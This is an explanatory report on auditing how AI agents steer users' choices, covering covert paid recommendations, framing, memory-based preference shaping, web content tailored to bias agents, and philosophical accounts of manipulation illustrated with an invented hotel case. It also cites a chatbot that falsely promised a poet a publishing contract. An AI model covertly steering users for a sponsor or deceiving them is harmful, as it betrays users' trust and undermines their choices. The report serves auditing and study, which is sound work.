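# Auditing Why AI Agents Influence What People Choose and Notice

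## How an AI agent comes to influence a choice

An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and answers questions, searches the web, uses software tools or acts for a person. The simplest example is a chatbot that recommends products. People ask agents which laptop to buy, which treatment to raise with a doctor and which flight to take, and the reply affects both what they choose and which options they hear about. Auditing this influence means finding out whether the agent changed a choice, what in the system caused the change, and whose interest it served. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and comes from shopping and advertising, where researchers can count recommendations and purchases.

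Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a morning flight from Boston to Chicago under $300. The assistant searches and recommends one flight with two sentences of explanation, and the traveller books it. An auditor has to explain both why the agent recommended that flight and why the traveller accepted it. The agent may have picked it because it was the cheapest, because it was first in the search results, or because the company behind the assistant has a deal with the airline. The traveller may have booked it because it suited her, because she trusts the assistant, or because she never saw another flight. An agent can strongly favour one airline without changing what anyone books, if its users all check elsewhere. It can also pick almost at random and still determine what people book, if they take the first flight it names. Auditors can learn why an agent recommends a flight by testing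 the agent, but they need experiments on people to learn why travellers accept the recommendation.

### Where influence can enter

An AI agent takes several steps between receiving a request and replying, and someone can influence each of them. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, trace these steps in a design modelled on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that works over messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack.

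The first steps happen before the traveller types anything. The operator (the company that offers the assistant) writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's words and that the user usually never sees. A line in it about preferred partner airlines is included in every conversation. The agent also loads its memory, which is its notes from earlier sessions. Suppose the notes say that the traveller likes Northline, an invented airline, but the only basis for this is that the agent suggested Northline last spring and she agreed. The agent's old suggestion now appears to be her own preference. Qiu and Mei point out that the beneficiary of such an association pays nothing per answer, and that the association never expires by itself.

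Next the agent gathers information. It retrieves web pages, so whoever writes or ranks those pages affects what the model reads. It also picks a tool, such as one booking service rather than another. If only one of two services lists a given flight and the agent queries the other, no later step can recover that flight. Suppose the agent queries the service that lists the flight half the time, and recommends the flight in 60% of the runs in which it appears. The agent then recommends the flight in 30% of all runs. If a partnership raises that service's share of queries to 90%, the figure rises to 54%, although the ranking and the wording haven't changed. Qiu and Mei call this a cascade. They compare it with search engines that favour their own services, where a competitor drops down the page but a patient user can still find it, whereas an agent's user has no results page to scroll through.

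In a flight search tool, the agent sets filters and a sort order, such as nonstop only, departures before ten, and cheapest first. Then it ranks the results and writes the answer. Its wording can also influence the choice, since "arrives in good time for lunch" and "leaves at 6:10" can describe the same flight.

After answering, the agent may suggest a next step, such as adding a hotel or joining a loyalty scheme, and people often take the easiest next step. Agents that run on a schedule can also message a traveller unprompted, for example about falling fares, which a chatbot that only replies cannot do.

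### Influence as a difference between two probabilities

A suspicious-looking line in a system prompt does not prove that the line did anything. The agent might have named the same flight without it. Qiu and Mei therefore define commercial influence by comparison with what would have happened otherwise:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u is the user and her preferences, and c is the context, such as the request and the conversation so far. The bar means "given". π is the intervention under test, for example the line about partner airlines, and ∅ is its absence. The first term is the probability that the agent recommends x with the intervention in place. The second term, the baseline, is the same probability with the intervention removed and everything else unchanged. The formula uses probabilities because language models usually vary their output from run to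 run, so one recommendation proves very little.

In an invented test, an auditor sends the traveller's request 200 times with the line in the system prompt and 200 times without it. Northline's flight appears 124 times with the line (62%) and 70 times without it (35%). The line's influence for this user and request is 27 percentage points.

The "do" comes from causal inference and means that the auditor sets a factor rather than just observing it. An auditor who couldn't edit the prompt might instead compare two existing apps, one with the line and one without. But if the first app's users were mostly members of Northline's loyalty scheme, its agent would recommend Northline more often even without the line, so the difference between the apps would combine the effects of the line and the membership.

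The baseline is whatever the system does without π, which need not be neutral or good for the user. In the example, the agent picks Northline 35% of the time with no instruction, and that figure may already reflect a lean from training data or from the order of the search results. Qiu and Mei list constructing a sound baseline as an open problem, since commercial framing and a model's own biases both work through emphasis and omission. A positive difference also does not prove harm. If Northline's flight is the better one, the 27-point increase helped travellers, and Qiu and Mei accept that people short of time can gain from a system that brings relevant products forward. "Steering" is a narrower term than "influence" and means influence that serves someone other than the user. Whether a given case of steering amounts to manipulation is a further dispute.

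The formula applies both to the product the agent recommends and to the product the user selects, and it helps to keep the two separate. Suppose 70% of travellers book Northline when the agent recommends it, and 20% do when it recommends another airline. If the line in the prompt raises Northline recommendations by 27 points, it raises bookings by 0.27 × (0.70 − 0.20), or 13.5 points, which is half its effect on recommendations. This holds only if the line changes nothing except which flight the agent recommends. If it also makes the agent's pitch warmer, the 70% will change too, and an auditor cannot find out by how much from tests on the agent alone.

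### Four tiers, from a product's name to a person's tastes

Whether anyone can find an intervention depends heavily on what it acts on. Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers, from visible to hidden.

In the first tier, the agent mentions a product. The traveller reads "Northline, 9:40", and if Northline paid for the mention, the paid content is visible on the screen. An auditor can search answers for brand names. Even in this tier, the easiest to audit, readers often miss promotion inside an answer, and those who notice it cannot see which airline the agent would otherwise have mentioned.

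The second tier is framing. The agent promotes a category or a way of seeing the problem, and the product profits from it. In one of Qiu and Mei's examples, a maker that dominates the treadmill market pays for the advice to invest in a good treadmill. In another, supplement manufacturers sponsor answers about fatigue that dwell on vitamin deficiency and pass over habits. The arithmetic runs through a middle variable, the category X:

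P(x | u, c) = Σ P(x | X, u, c) · P(X | u, c), summed over the categories X

Suppose the agent brings up treadmills in 20% of fitness conversations, and half of those conversations lead to the dominant brand. The brand then comes up in 10% of fitness conversations. If the agent mentions treadmills twice as often, the brand also comes up twice as often, even though nobody has promoted the brand directly. A search for brand names misses the cause because there is no sponsored phrase to find. The auditor needs to compare the sponsored answer with the one the same agent would have given without the sponsor, and look for what the sponsored answer left out.

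The third tier is redirection of action, where the middle variable is the user's next situation, such as the link she opens, the tool the agent calls, or the follow-up question she taps. "Check reviews before you buy" is sound advice, but if the agent always links to the same review site, it is also worth money to that site. Comparing two versions of the answer is no longer enough, since both can be accurate and balanced. The auditor must find out what the user did afterwards, much of it outside the conversation, and estimate what she would have done without the prompt. Perplexity's sponsored follow-up questions, which the company has reportedly phased out, are one of the few deployed examples Qiu and Mei could cite.

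In the fourth tier, the agent shapes the user's preferences. Over months, it keeps favouring certain brands, or keeps treating a low price as more important than a long warranty, and the user comes to want what it favours. The middle variable is now the set of preferences she brings to later conversations. Because the influence builds up across conversations, an auditor has to follow people over time and separate the agent's effect from the effects of friends, other advertising and ordinary changes of mind. The user's own account is also unreliable, because the preference feels like her own.

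This order is a tendency rather than a strict rule. Qiu and Mei note that a branded object in a generated image can be harder to detect than a slant in a text, and that one answer can work on several tiers at once while only the product's name is easy to detect. They also have less evidence for the higher tiers. For the second and third, they rely largely on demonstrations that such influence is feasible, and for the fourth, they found little direct evidence from deployed commercial systems. The framework can therefore help an auditor decide where to look and anticipate how hard detection will be, but it gives no estimate of how much of each kind of influence exists.

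### What the companies have deployed

The companies behind the large commercial assistants that carry advertising say they use a version of the first tier in which the ad is separate from the answer. Qiu and Mei reviewed the companies' documentation as of May 2026 and found no public description of a production system that runs an open auction for placing sponsored content inside generated text. Researchers have proposed such auctions, including some over individual words.

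Their review describes how three of the companies handle ads or shopping. Microsoft states that ads in Copilot appear below the answer, that the whole conversation in a session triggers them, and that an "ad voice" explains how the ad relates to the conversation. Google states that ads from its existing campaigns can appear above and below AI Overviews, the generated summaries on its search page, and within them in some markets. Perplexity lets users in the United States buy products directly. It states that an algorithm ranks the listings and that advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products.

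*Claude is a space to think* commits Anthropic to keeping its assistant Claude free of advertising, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no advertiser influence on answers and no product placements that the user did not ask for. The commitment still stood in October 2026, with a promise to explain any change. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from answers give a company reason to maximise the time people spend with the assistant, though the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic makes its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so this argument favours its own business model. OpenAI disputes the argument for its own product. Asad Awan, who leads product and engineering for its ads, told AdExchanger in *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* that the company does not use ads to keep people on the platform longer.

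OpenAI's ChatGPT has changed the most. The company began testing ads on 9 February 2026 with adult users in the United States on the Free and Go plans (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). By the end of August, it reported ads in more than 40 countries and revenue running at $1 billion a year. OpenAI says that it labels ads and separates them from the answer, and that they do not influence it. *Ads in ChatGPT*, its help page for advertisers, describes an auction that weighs each bid by the ad's expected relevance and uses the conversation as one of its signals. According to AdExchanger, a separate model called the "orchestrator" summarises the conversation and fetches candidate ads. Search Engine Land reported Awan as saying that the model that writes the answer has no information about the ads on display unless the user asks about one.

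If all this works as OpenAI describes it, the conversation affects the ad, but the ad does not affect the conversation. Evidence against ads inside answers is therefore not evidence against labelled ads beside them. But this is OpenAI's description of its own design, and an outside test would have to compare answers to the same requests with ads on and off. The description also covers only the recommendation, and an ad for Northline under an even-handed answer can still be the reason the traveller flies Northline.

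Since May the formats have moved closer to conversation. In September OpenAI started testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks an ad can start a chat with an agent that a business sponsors. The brand decides which material the agent answers from, such as a product feed or a help centre, according to an OpenAI executive at an event covered in AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*. These chats are still labelled and kept separate from ChatGPT's ordinary answers, but every answer in them draws on the seller's own material, and the agent has room to frame its answers and suggest next steps.

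*Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, published in November, announced that companies can claim a profile and, in some cases, publish a Business Agent without paying. OpenAI's head of monetization, Benji Shomair, told reporters that the agent behind the free and sponsored options "should be the same," according to Digiday's *OpenAI's new business agents give brands a free way into the conversation*. Companies can also upload feeds of prices and stock, which OpenAI expects to make ChatGPT's product answers more accurate, the Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT, Letting Companies Claim Profiles*. Claiming a profile does not guarantee more prominence, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT could soon let you talk directly to businesses*. But sellers now have an official way to get information into ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's promise about ads does not cover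 it because nobody has bought an ad.

### Influence without a sponsor

Payment is only one way a commercial interest can influence a recommendation. A platform can also favour its own products. Outsiders can influence the agent without the platform's help by tailoring web pages and product descriptions to the model that will read them. Among the studies that Qiu and Mei collect, one found that such techniques can raise a source's visibility in generated answers by up to about 40%. In another, manipulated web content made Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times as likely to recommend a particular camera. Even an ad-free assistant is vulnerable to this if it reads the web. The remedies differ even when the effect on the user looks the same. Qiu and Mei match paid promotion with disclosure, self-preference with antitrust enforcement, and outside manipulation with better security.

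Some influence serves nobody in particular. Qiu and Mei cite an audit of AI shopping agents by Allouah and colleagues, which found strong biases towards certain positions on the page that differed between model providers. An agent with such a bias may send the traveller to whichever flight happened to load in the favoured position. Qiu and Mei's definition of commercial influence would exclude this case because it requires an identifiable interest. The difference between the two probabilities still includes it, and an auditor can measure that difference by swapping the order of the flights, just as they would measure the effect of a paid line in the system prompt.

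## What counts as manipulation and what as respect for autonomy

A test can show that a payment changed a recommendation without showing whether the operator wronged anybody. Suppose the traveller who flew to Chicago asks her agent for a hotel near her meeting for under $200. Two invented hotels, the Alder and the Birch, suit her equally well, with the same price, ratings and walking distance from her meeting. The agent recommends the Alder, whose owner pays the operator for recommendations, and doesn't label the recommendation as paid. Everything it says about the hotel is true. She books the Alder, enjoys her stay and would go back.

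The agent names each hotel about half the time when the payment is switched off, but names the Alder nine times in ten when it is on, so the payment steered the recommendation. Whether this is also manipulation or a failure to respect the user's autonomy depends on how those terms are defined, and philosophers disagree about both. An auditor who hasn't chosen definitions before testing can choose the ones that fit the result.

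### Autonomy

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes autonomy as the capacity to make meaningfully independent decisions, which requires competency and authenticity. Competency means a person can think a choice through, form an intention and act on it. Authenticity means she would, on reflection, endorse the values and desires she acts on as her own. She needn't reflect on every purchase, but she must be able to in principle.

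The idea of reflective endorsement owes most to Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin. Frankfurt, writing about free will in 1971, distinguished wanting something from wanting to have that want. His example is an addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't. If he gives in, he acts on his strongest desire, but not one he identifies with. Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on such desires and to accept them, or try to change them, in light of higher-order values. Since somebody could have planted those values too, he added that the reflection must be free of manipulation and deception. An auditor therefore can't use endorsement to show that nobody manipulated the user, because endorsement only counts if nobody did. In practice, the auditor can tell the user the relevant facts before asking for her endorsement. The traveller's pleasure in the Alder doesn't yet count as endorsement,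 because she doesn't know about the payment.

Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), put more weight on a person's circumstances. To be autonomous, a person needs not only the mental abilities but also an adequate range of options and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation. In one of his examples, a man has fallen into a pit with enough food to live on, and can decide only when to eat and when to scratch his ear. Even if he endorses every one of these decisions, his life isn't autonomous. Variety matters more than number, so a hundred near-identical hotels add little. Raz thought manipulation damages a person's independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, quotes his view that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

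AI agents blur that line, because an agent that names one hotel also reduces the options its user knows about. A traveller booking one night in Chicago can still look up other hotels in ten minutes, so Raz would have little objection to the loss of options. A patient whose agent never mentions one of two treatments is worse off, because she may not know the other treatment exists.

People can also feel in charge of a choice when somebody else has set its terms. The preprint *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) builds on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting and drifting. People opt when they confront a large, often irreversible decision as their own, and drift when inertia carries them into a future. Ji argues that an AI system can make people look as if they are opting when they are drifting. They see a ranked set of paths,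 pick one and feel no force, but the ranking has already made some futures look realistic and pushed others out of sight, and adding options doesn't solve the problem.

Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months a chatbot praised them, promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and told him where to go to sign it. The meeting never took place. He later printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office in Hangzhou. Ji's argument is conceptual and concerns careers and vocations, so not all of it applies to choosing a hotel room. But it gives a reason to treat "I felt free to choose" as evidence of how someone felt, and to check separately who set the filters, the order and the shortlist.

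### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how she decides. For the influence to be covert, the target must be unaware of it and unable to discover it easily if she tried to work out what was affecting her.

The argument for this view is that people can weigh an influence they know about. A buyer who knows that a salesman earns a commission, for example, can discount his praise. Susser and colleagues apply this point to a psychiatrist's ads. They consider an ad with contact details ordinary information when it is shown to visitors to a health website, but manipulation when it is shown only to people whom the advertiser suspects of depression, and only at the hours when they are thought to feel worst. They also condemn native advertising, which imitates non-commercial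 content. An unlabelled paid recommendation in an agent's answer is very similar to native advertising.

Guilt trips are the standard counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* takes one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is dangerous. Over a whole weekend, he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels terrible and cancels. Mike seems to have manipulated her openly. Klenk adds an online case. Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, starts to see ads for baby products as she approaches thirty. She knows exactly why they appear and does her best to ignore them, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

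Susser and colleagues reply that people who seem to manipulate openly have usually tried to hide their strategy and failed. That may be true of many guilt trips, but it doesn't fit Mike, who believes that Janice ought to feel guilty and has nothing to hide.

Klenk's other objection, which doesn't rely on intuitions about Janice, is that if manipulation must be hidden, whether someone is a manipulator depends on the alertness of the people he targets, or on luck. A car salesman who plays on his customers' pride would manipulate only those who miss it, though he does the same thing to all of them. Requiring manipulation to be hidden also suggests the wrong remedy, which is to train the public and leave the salesman alone. Susser and colleagues partly answer this by distinguishing attempted from successful manipulation and treating the attempt at concealment as central. Auditors should keep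 that distinction and record a missing label as a fact about the system, however many users recognized the influence without it.

The opposite problem is that much harmless influence also goes unnoticed. Klenk mentions a nurse who helps with your operation without your ever noticing. An agent that sorts flights by departure time changes what people book, though few of them think about the sort order. These cases don't count as manipulation under the hidden-influence account, because it also requires an intention and an exploited weakness. An auditor would be wrong to shorten the account to "undisclosed means manipulative", because every agent would then fail, since its answers depend on many factors that no user has heard of.

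### Induced error and pressure

Noggle has defended a different view since 1996. On his account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. A belief falls short when it is false, an emotion when it doesn't suit the situation, and attention when it is on something that matters little to the choice at hand. The model case is Iago, who leads Othello into false beliefs, unfounded suspicion and misplaced rage. For AI agents, the attention standard is the useful one because it covers answers that contain no false statement. An agent that spends three sentences on the Alder's rooftop bar and none on the roadworks outside has misdirected a guest who asked for somewhere quiet.

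Nagging is the hard case for this view. A teenager who asks for a new phone every day until a parent gives in hasn't caused a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle answers in a 2025 book that acting against one's own better judgement is also a mistake. The parent buys the phone while still thinking it's a bad idea, so the nagging worked by inducing a mistake. In his survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle leaves open whether this will convince people. The obvious problem is a parent who calmly decides that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, since she has made no identifiable mistake but has still been nagged into buying it.

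Supporters of the error view also disagree about whose standard counts. In Noggle's 1996 version, the manipulator tries to induce what he regards as a fault. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls this account "influencer-centered" and rates it the most significant attempt to clarify the concept. Others, such as the philosopher Jason Hanna, use an objective standard. Auditors have a practical reason to prefer an objective standard, because they can check whether a user's belief about a hotel is false but would struggle to establish what a language model regards as false.

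Some philosophers instead explain manipulation in terms of pressure. They place it between persuasion, which applies no pressure, and coercion, which applies so much that no reasonable person would resist. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave the classic example in their 1986 history of informed consent. A doctor lets a patient know that she'll be upset if he refuses a drug. He isn't convinced that he needs it, but he takes it to stay on good terms with her. He could have refused, though it would have been awkward.

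Misdirection can manipulate people without pressuring them, as a conjuror's trick or a well-placed lie does. Most philosophers who write about pressure accept this and claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate, so an agent that never pressures its users may still manipulate them. In 1978, Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas by defining manipulation as deception or playing on a supposed weakness. His definition covers the examples much better than either idea alone, but it doesn't explain why lying and sulking should belong to the same category.

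### Indifference to the user's reasons

On Klenk's account, a manipulator aims to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and does not care whether that method shows her any reasons she may have for it. She may have good reasons, and the manipulator may even care that she does, as a parent or a well-meaning policymaker might. The account does not require secrecy, error or pressure.

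The strongest example for this view comes from the philosopher Moti Gorin. A politician persuades voters with sound arguments only because she expects such arguments to win the election. She hides no facts and causes no false beliefs, but Klenk considers her a manipulator because she would have used bad arguments just as readily if they had worked better. Many people will find this plausible. An agent that gives accurate reasons for choosing a hotel only because they sell rooms is in the same position, and it will stay accurate only as long as that sells rooms.

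In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) renamed the fault "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested laziness, whereas good manipulators take great care over their methods. The newer version also no longer requires an intention and is based instead on the function of the influence. A subscription that takes one click to start and a long struggle to cancel has the function of keeping customers subscribed, whatever its designers intended. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people watching, and its choice of video doesn't depend on whether the viewer has a reason to watch it.

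This account counts a lot of influence as manipulation. People who dress up for a job interview want to make a good impression and seldom ask whether the suit reveals a reason to hire them. The encyclopedia uses that example against defining manipulation as non-rational influence, and it seems to be just as much a problem for Klenk's account. He concedes that his view risks covering too much of generative AI. If a developer has tuned a model to write answers that people like, then on a strict reading much of what it writes, including help with homework, is indifferent to their reasons.

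Klenk tentatively suggests testing for manipulation by comparing the method an influencer chose with the one it would have chosen in order to reveal reasons. In the traveller's case, an answer written to show her the reasons would have named both hotels and said that neither was better, but the agent named only one. The gap is visible but modest, and an auditor could grade such gaps by size instead of classifying every answer as manipulative or not.

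### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked for what competing definitions of manipulation have in common. They found four axes along which the definitions vary and discussed how one might measure each.

**Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Carroll and colleagues use diagrams in which arrows run from the system's decisions, through features of the world, to the reward. If a route passes through the user's beliefs, the system has an incentive to change them. For example, if the reward is completed bookings, a route runs from the recommendation, through the user's opinion of the Alder, to the booking. An auditor needs the training objective to identify such incentives, and also the training data, because a model can pick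 up manipulative habits by imitating text that contains them. An incentive alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because the system may never have learned to act on it.

**Intent.** Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, and they make no claim about machine minds. Under one definition they review, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and the action was at least as good as any alternative according to the system's own world model and goals. Auditors can't simply read off a language model's world model or goals. Carroll and colleagues suggest watching whether a system adapts to keep its influence when circumstances change. For example, an auditor might forbid the agent to mention guest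 reviews. If the agent then starts to warn that rooms are running out, and the Alder's bookings hold steady, it behaves like a system pursuing bookings. If it doesn't adapt and bookings fall, mentioning reviews was probably a habit.

To assess **covertness**, the auditor has to find out how far people are unaware of the way a system is trying to change them. Asking them is the simplest method, but it works badly because users have mistaken ideas about how systems operate, and a question such as "did the assistant push you towards this hotel?" invites a yes. As a proxy, Carroll and colleagues propose measuring how well people understand the system, for instance by testing whether they can predict its behaviour. They don't settle what has to be hidden, which might be how the agent decides, how the developer trained it, or the fact that an AI system is involved at all.

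One definition holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it, so the auditor has to say what would have happened otherwise. Comparing the user with her earlier self doesn't work, because people change anyway and some changes are the purpose of the service, as when a maths tutor changes a pupil's beliefs about fractions. Comparing her with someone who had no recommender gives a different amount of harm depending on whether "no recommender" means, for example, a random list, a competitor's product or no service at all. Deciding which changes in belief or taste are bad also requires a value judgement, which measurement can't supply.

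Carroll and colleagues don't say which combination of the four makes an influence manipulative. *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, uses the term "laundry list" approach for theories that count an influence as manipulative when it meets some or all of a set of conditions. Two auditors with identical observations can reach opposite verdicts if one requires all four and the other requires only two.

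Carroll and colleagues lean towards requiring manipulation to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if she assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. Janice was neither persuaded nor coerced. She knew what her father was doing and hardly welcomed it, but she could still have got on the plane.

### Whether a system without clear intentions can manipulate

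The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests layouts, notifications and content, and keeps whatever makes people buy more. It could easily arrive at a design that everyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it, but no person did, and the algorithm doesn't have intentions in the way a person does.

Theories that say manipulation requires a definite plan to lead someone astray have trouble accounting even for how people manipulate each other. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to get his way and be reckless about how he does it, and that he needn't be aware of this aim. Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make them feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. Small children manipulate their parents long before they can form the elaborate intentions that some definitions require.

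One position on machines drops the requirement of intent altogether, while another keeps it and concludes that software can't manipulate. In between, some philosophers allow that machines manipulate in a looser sense. Klenk would call the algorithm manipulative because it selects designs without regard to whether they show users their reasons. One could also blame the designer for not taking enough care to keep the system from using manipulative methods. Legal systems differ on a similar question. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

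Carroll and colleagues give the best argument for keeping intent as a condition for manipulation. A system that is still trying out random behaviour may once do something covert and harmful, and it seems wrong to call that manipulation. But this objection mostly doesn't apply to repeated behaviour. An agent that favours the Alder in nine runs out of ten isn't doing so by accident, whatever is going on inside it. An auditor can therefore report a regular pattern of influence without a theory of machine intention, and consider separately what the operator knew, wanted or neglected to check.

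The operator's intention is clear in the hotel case because it signed a contract with the Alder. In a harder version, there is no contract. The operator has tuned the agent to maximise completed bookings, and the agent now favours the Alder because a countdown clock on the hotel's page hurries people along. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, there is no obvious manipulator here, except perhaps whoever put up the clock, whereas Klenk's definition applies as easily as it did when there was a contract.

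### The hotel under each account

The original case looks like manipulation under the hidden-influence account. The operator arranged the influence on purpose, and the traveller had no easy way to discover it. It is unclear whether the agent exploited a weakness. It relied on her readiness to accept the first suggestion from an assistant she trusts. Calling that a weakness is reasonable if she trusts the assistant because she thinks it acts on her behalf, but less so if she picks hotels at random and would have accepted any of them.

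The error account is harder to apply. Her belief that the Alder suits her is true. She may also believe that the agent chose it on merit, which is false or at best half true. This false belief matters only if it affected her choice, and it did not if she would have booked the same hotel after learning about the payment. On the pressure account she was not manipulated, since nobody pushed her. On Klenk's account the verdict depends on how the operator built the system, and it is manipulation if payment and expected bookings are enough to explain both the agent's choice of hotel and its wording.

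Small changes to the facts move these verdicts in different directions. "Yes" in the table means manipulation.

| Change to the case | Hidden influence | Induced error | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, if her trust counts as a weak point | Only if a false belief about how the agent chose led her to book | No | Yes, if payment and expected bookings explain the pick and the wording |
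| She reads and understands a clear label | No | No | No | Same as the original |
| There is no label, and the agent claims to have chosen purely on merit | Same as the original | Yes, if she relied on the claim | No | Same as the original, with stronger evidence |
| There is a clear label, but the agent keeps urging the Alder after she declines | No | Yes, if she gives in against her own judgement | Yes | Yes, if it repeats itself because repetition works |
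| There is no label, payment only breaks ties, and the answer adds that the Birch is just as good | Same as the original, though weaker | Hard to find an error | No | Probably not |

Labeling an agent's influence answers the charge of manipulation under Susser and colleagues' hidden-influence account, but makes no difference under Klenk's. An agent that honestly explains that the options are tied but doesn't mention the payment does well by Klenk's account, yet is still open to the charge under the hidden-influence account. An operator that says "we disclose everything" has therefore answered only one of several criticisms.

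The operator might also say that the hotels were equal and one of them had to come first, so it may as well have been the one that paid. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, similarly argue that every cafeteria has to put something at eye level. The encyclopedia responds with the example of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. An agent also has to present its options in some order, but that doesn't make every reason for the order acceptable. This reply is weaker for the hotel than for the subway, because the rival candidate misses his interview, while the traveller has lost nothing she can point to. The Birch is closer to the rival candidate, because it loses four in ten of the bookings it would otherwise have had, assuming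 every recommendation leads to a booking.

The traveller's gladness may not rule out harm. Susser and colleagues hold that even well-meant manipulation harms its target, because the basic harm is to the process of deciding, whatever the outcome. They quote T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would choose better. The traveller's case differs slightly because she asked the agent to choose for her. If the operator wronged her, it was by giving the Alder's owner a say in a decision she had left to the agent alone.

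Others doubt that manipulation has much to do with autonomy. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply to Susser and colleagues that a person can be fully autonomous and manipulated at once, and that any loss of autonomy needs empirical proof. Sarah Buss argues that manipulated people usually still make their own choices, and that autonomous people wouldn't reject all manipulation, since courtship depends on a fair amount of it. The encyclopedia also includes an example of a friend who uses a manipulative trick to stop a woman from going back to an abusive partner she has firmly decided to leave, which helps her live by her own decision. Auditors would do well to record manipulation and loss of autonomy as separate findings, and to treat neither as proof that the operator acted wrongly on balance.

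### Questions an auditor can test

Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition of manipulation matters less than identifying which feature of an influence prompted the complaint and asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. Most of the features that distinguish one definition from another can become questions that auditors can answer by observation.

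1. **Did the agent disclose the factor?** The auditor checks whether the user could see, before she chose, that the Alder had paid, and whether ordinary users understand the notice. This decides the matter on the hidden-influence account.
2. **Was the factor relevant to the user's goal?** Distance from the meeting is relevant, and a payment to the operator isn't. A gap between what moved the recommendation and what the user asked for is evidence of indifference. It is evidence of induced error too, if the answer presents the irrelevant factor as a merit or draws her attention away from something she cares about.
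3. **Did the agent withhold better options?** The auditor needs the full set of hotels that the agent could have found, and a ranking by the user's own criteria. In the original case the answer is no, since the Birch was only as good. If the Birch had cost $40 less, the traveller would have suffered a harm she could count, and her range of options would have narrowed where it mattered.
4. **Did the agent keep pushing after the user declined?** Repeated prompts, invented scarcity and appeals to guilt are all visible in transcripts, and a label excuses none of them.
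5. **Would the user endorse the choice once told?** Carroll and colleagues propose asking people in advance how they want a system to influence them, and asking again after a change whether they approve of it. For the hotel, the auditor could tell travellers about the payment while they can still cancel for free, and count how many switch. It is better to ask before the stay, because a good night's sleep makes people forgiving. The auditor should also ask about the steering separately from the hotel, since a traveller may keep her room at the Alder and still object to the way the agent chose it.

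## Getting access to what users really see

To find out whether the Alder's payment changed the agent's recommendation, or whether the agent left out a cheaper hotel, an auditor has to see the recommendations and, ideally, how the agent produced them. Most outside auditors see only what a customer sees. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) attributes this to legal limits and to platforms that don't cooperate. As a result, auditors struggle to build representative samples and risk drawing biased conclusions.

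### Five levels of access

An auditor can study an agent through the consumer interface (the app or website that people use) or the API (the programming access that developers use). Users can also donate their chat histories. With more cooperation, the auditor can examine the operator's logs and system prompts, and the developer's training records and model weights (the numbers that the model learned in training).

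| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer interface | What a given kind of user sees, including the pick, the wording, the cited sources and the ads | Why the agent made that pick, and what it found but left out |
| API | Whether a change in the request or the options changes the answer, with the model and settings fixed | What people see in the app, which may use another model, system prompt or search tool |
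| Donated histories | What real users asked and saw over months, including any effect of the agent's memory | How typical the donors are, and what they would have seen otherwise |
| Operator logs and system prompts | Which instructions, searches and payments came before an answer | Whether any of them changed it, unless the operator also allows reruns |
| Weights and training records | What training rewarded, and whether the model itself favours some options | What the finished product showed a particular user |

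In the hotel case, an auditor can show through the interface alone that the agent names the Alder nine times in ten. To show that the payment is the reason, the auditor needs the same agent with the payment switched off, and only the operator can provide that. The API doesn't help much here, because the instruction about the Alder is in the operator's system prompt, which is missing when an auditor calls the model directly.

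The operator's logs would be the fastest way to find out what users see, but the operator decides what to hand over. The auditor can check the logs against conversations she collected earlier without telling the operator. If some of those conversations are missing, others probably are too. She can run the same check with chat histories donated by users. Donated histories are also the best evidence of what happens to people with a long history on a service, although people who volunteer their chats may differ from those who don't, and may delete the embarrassing ones first.

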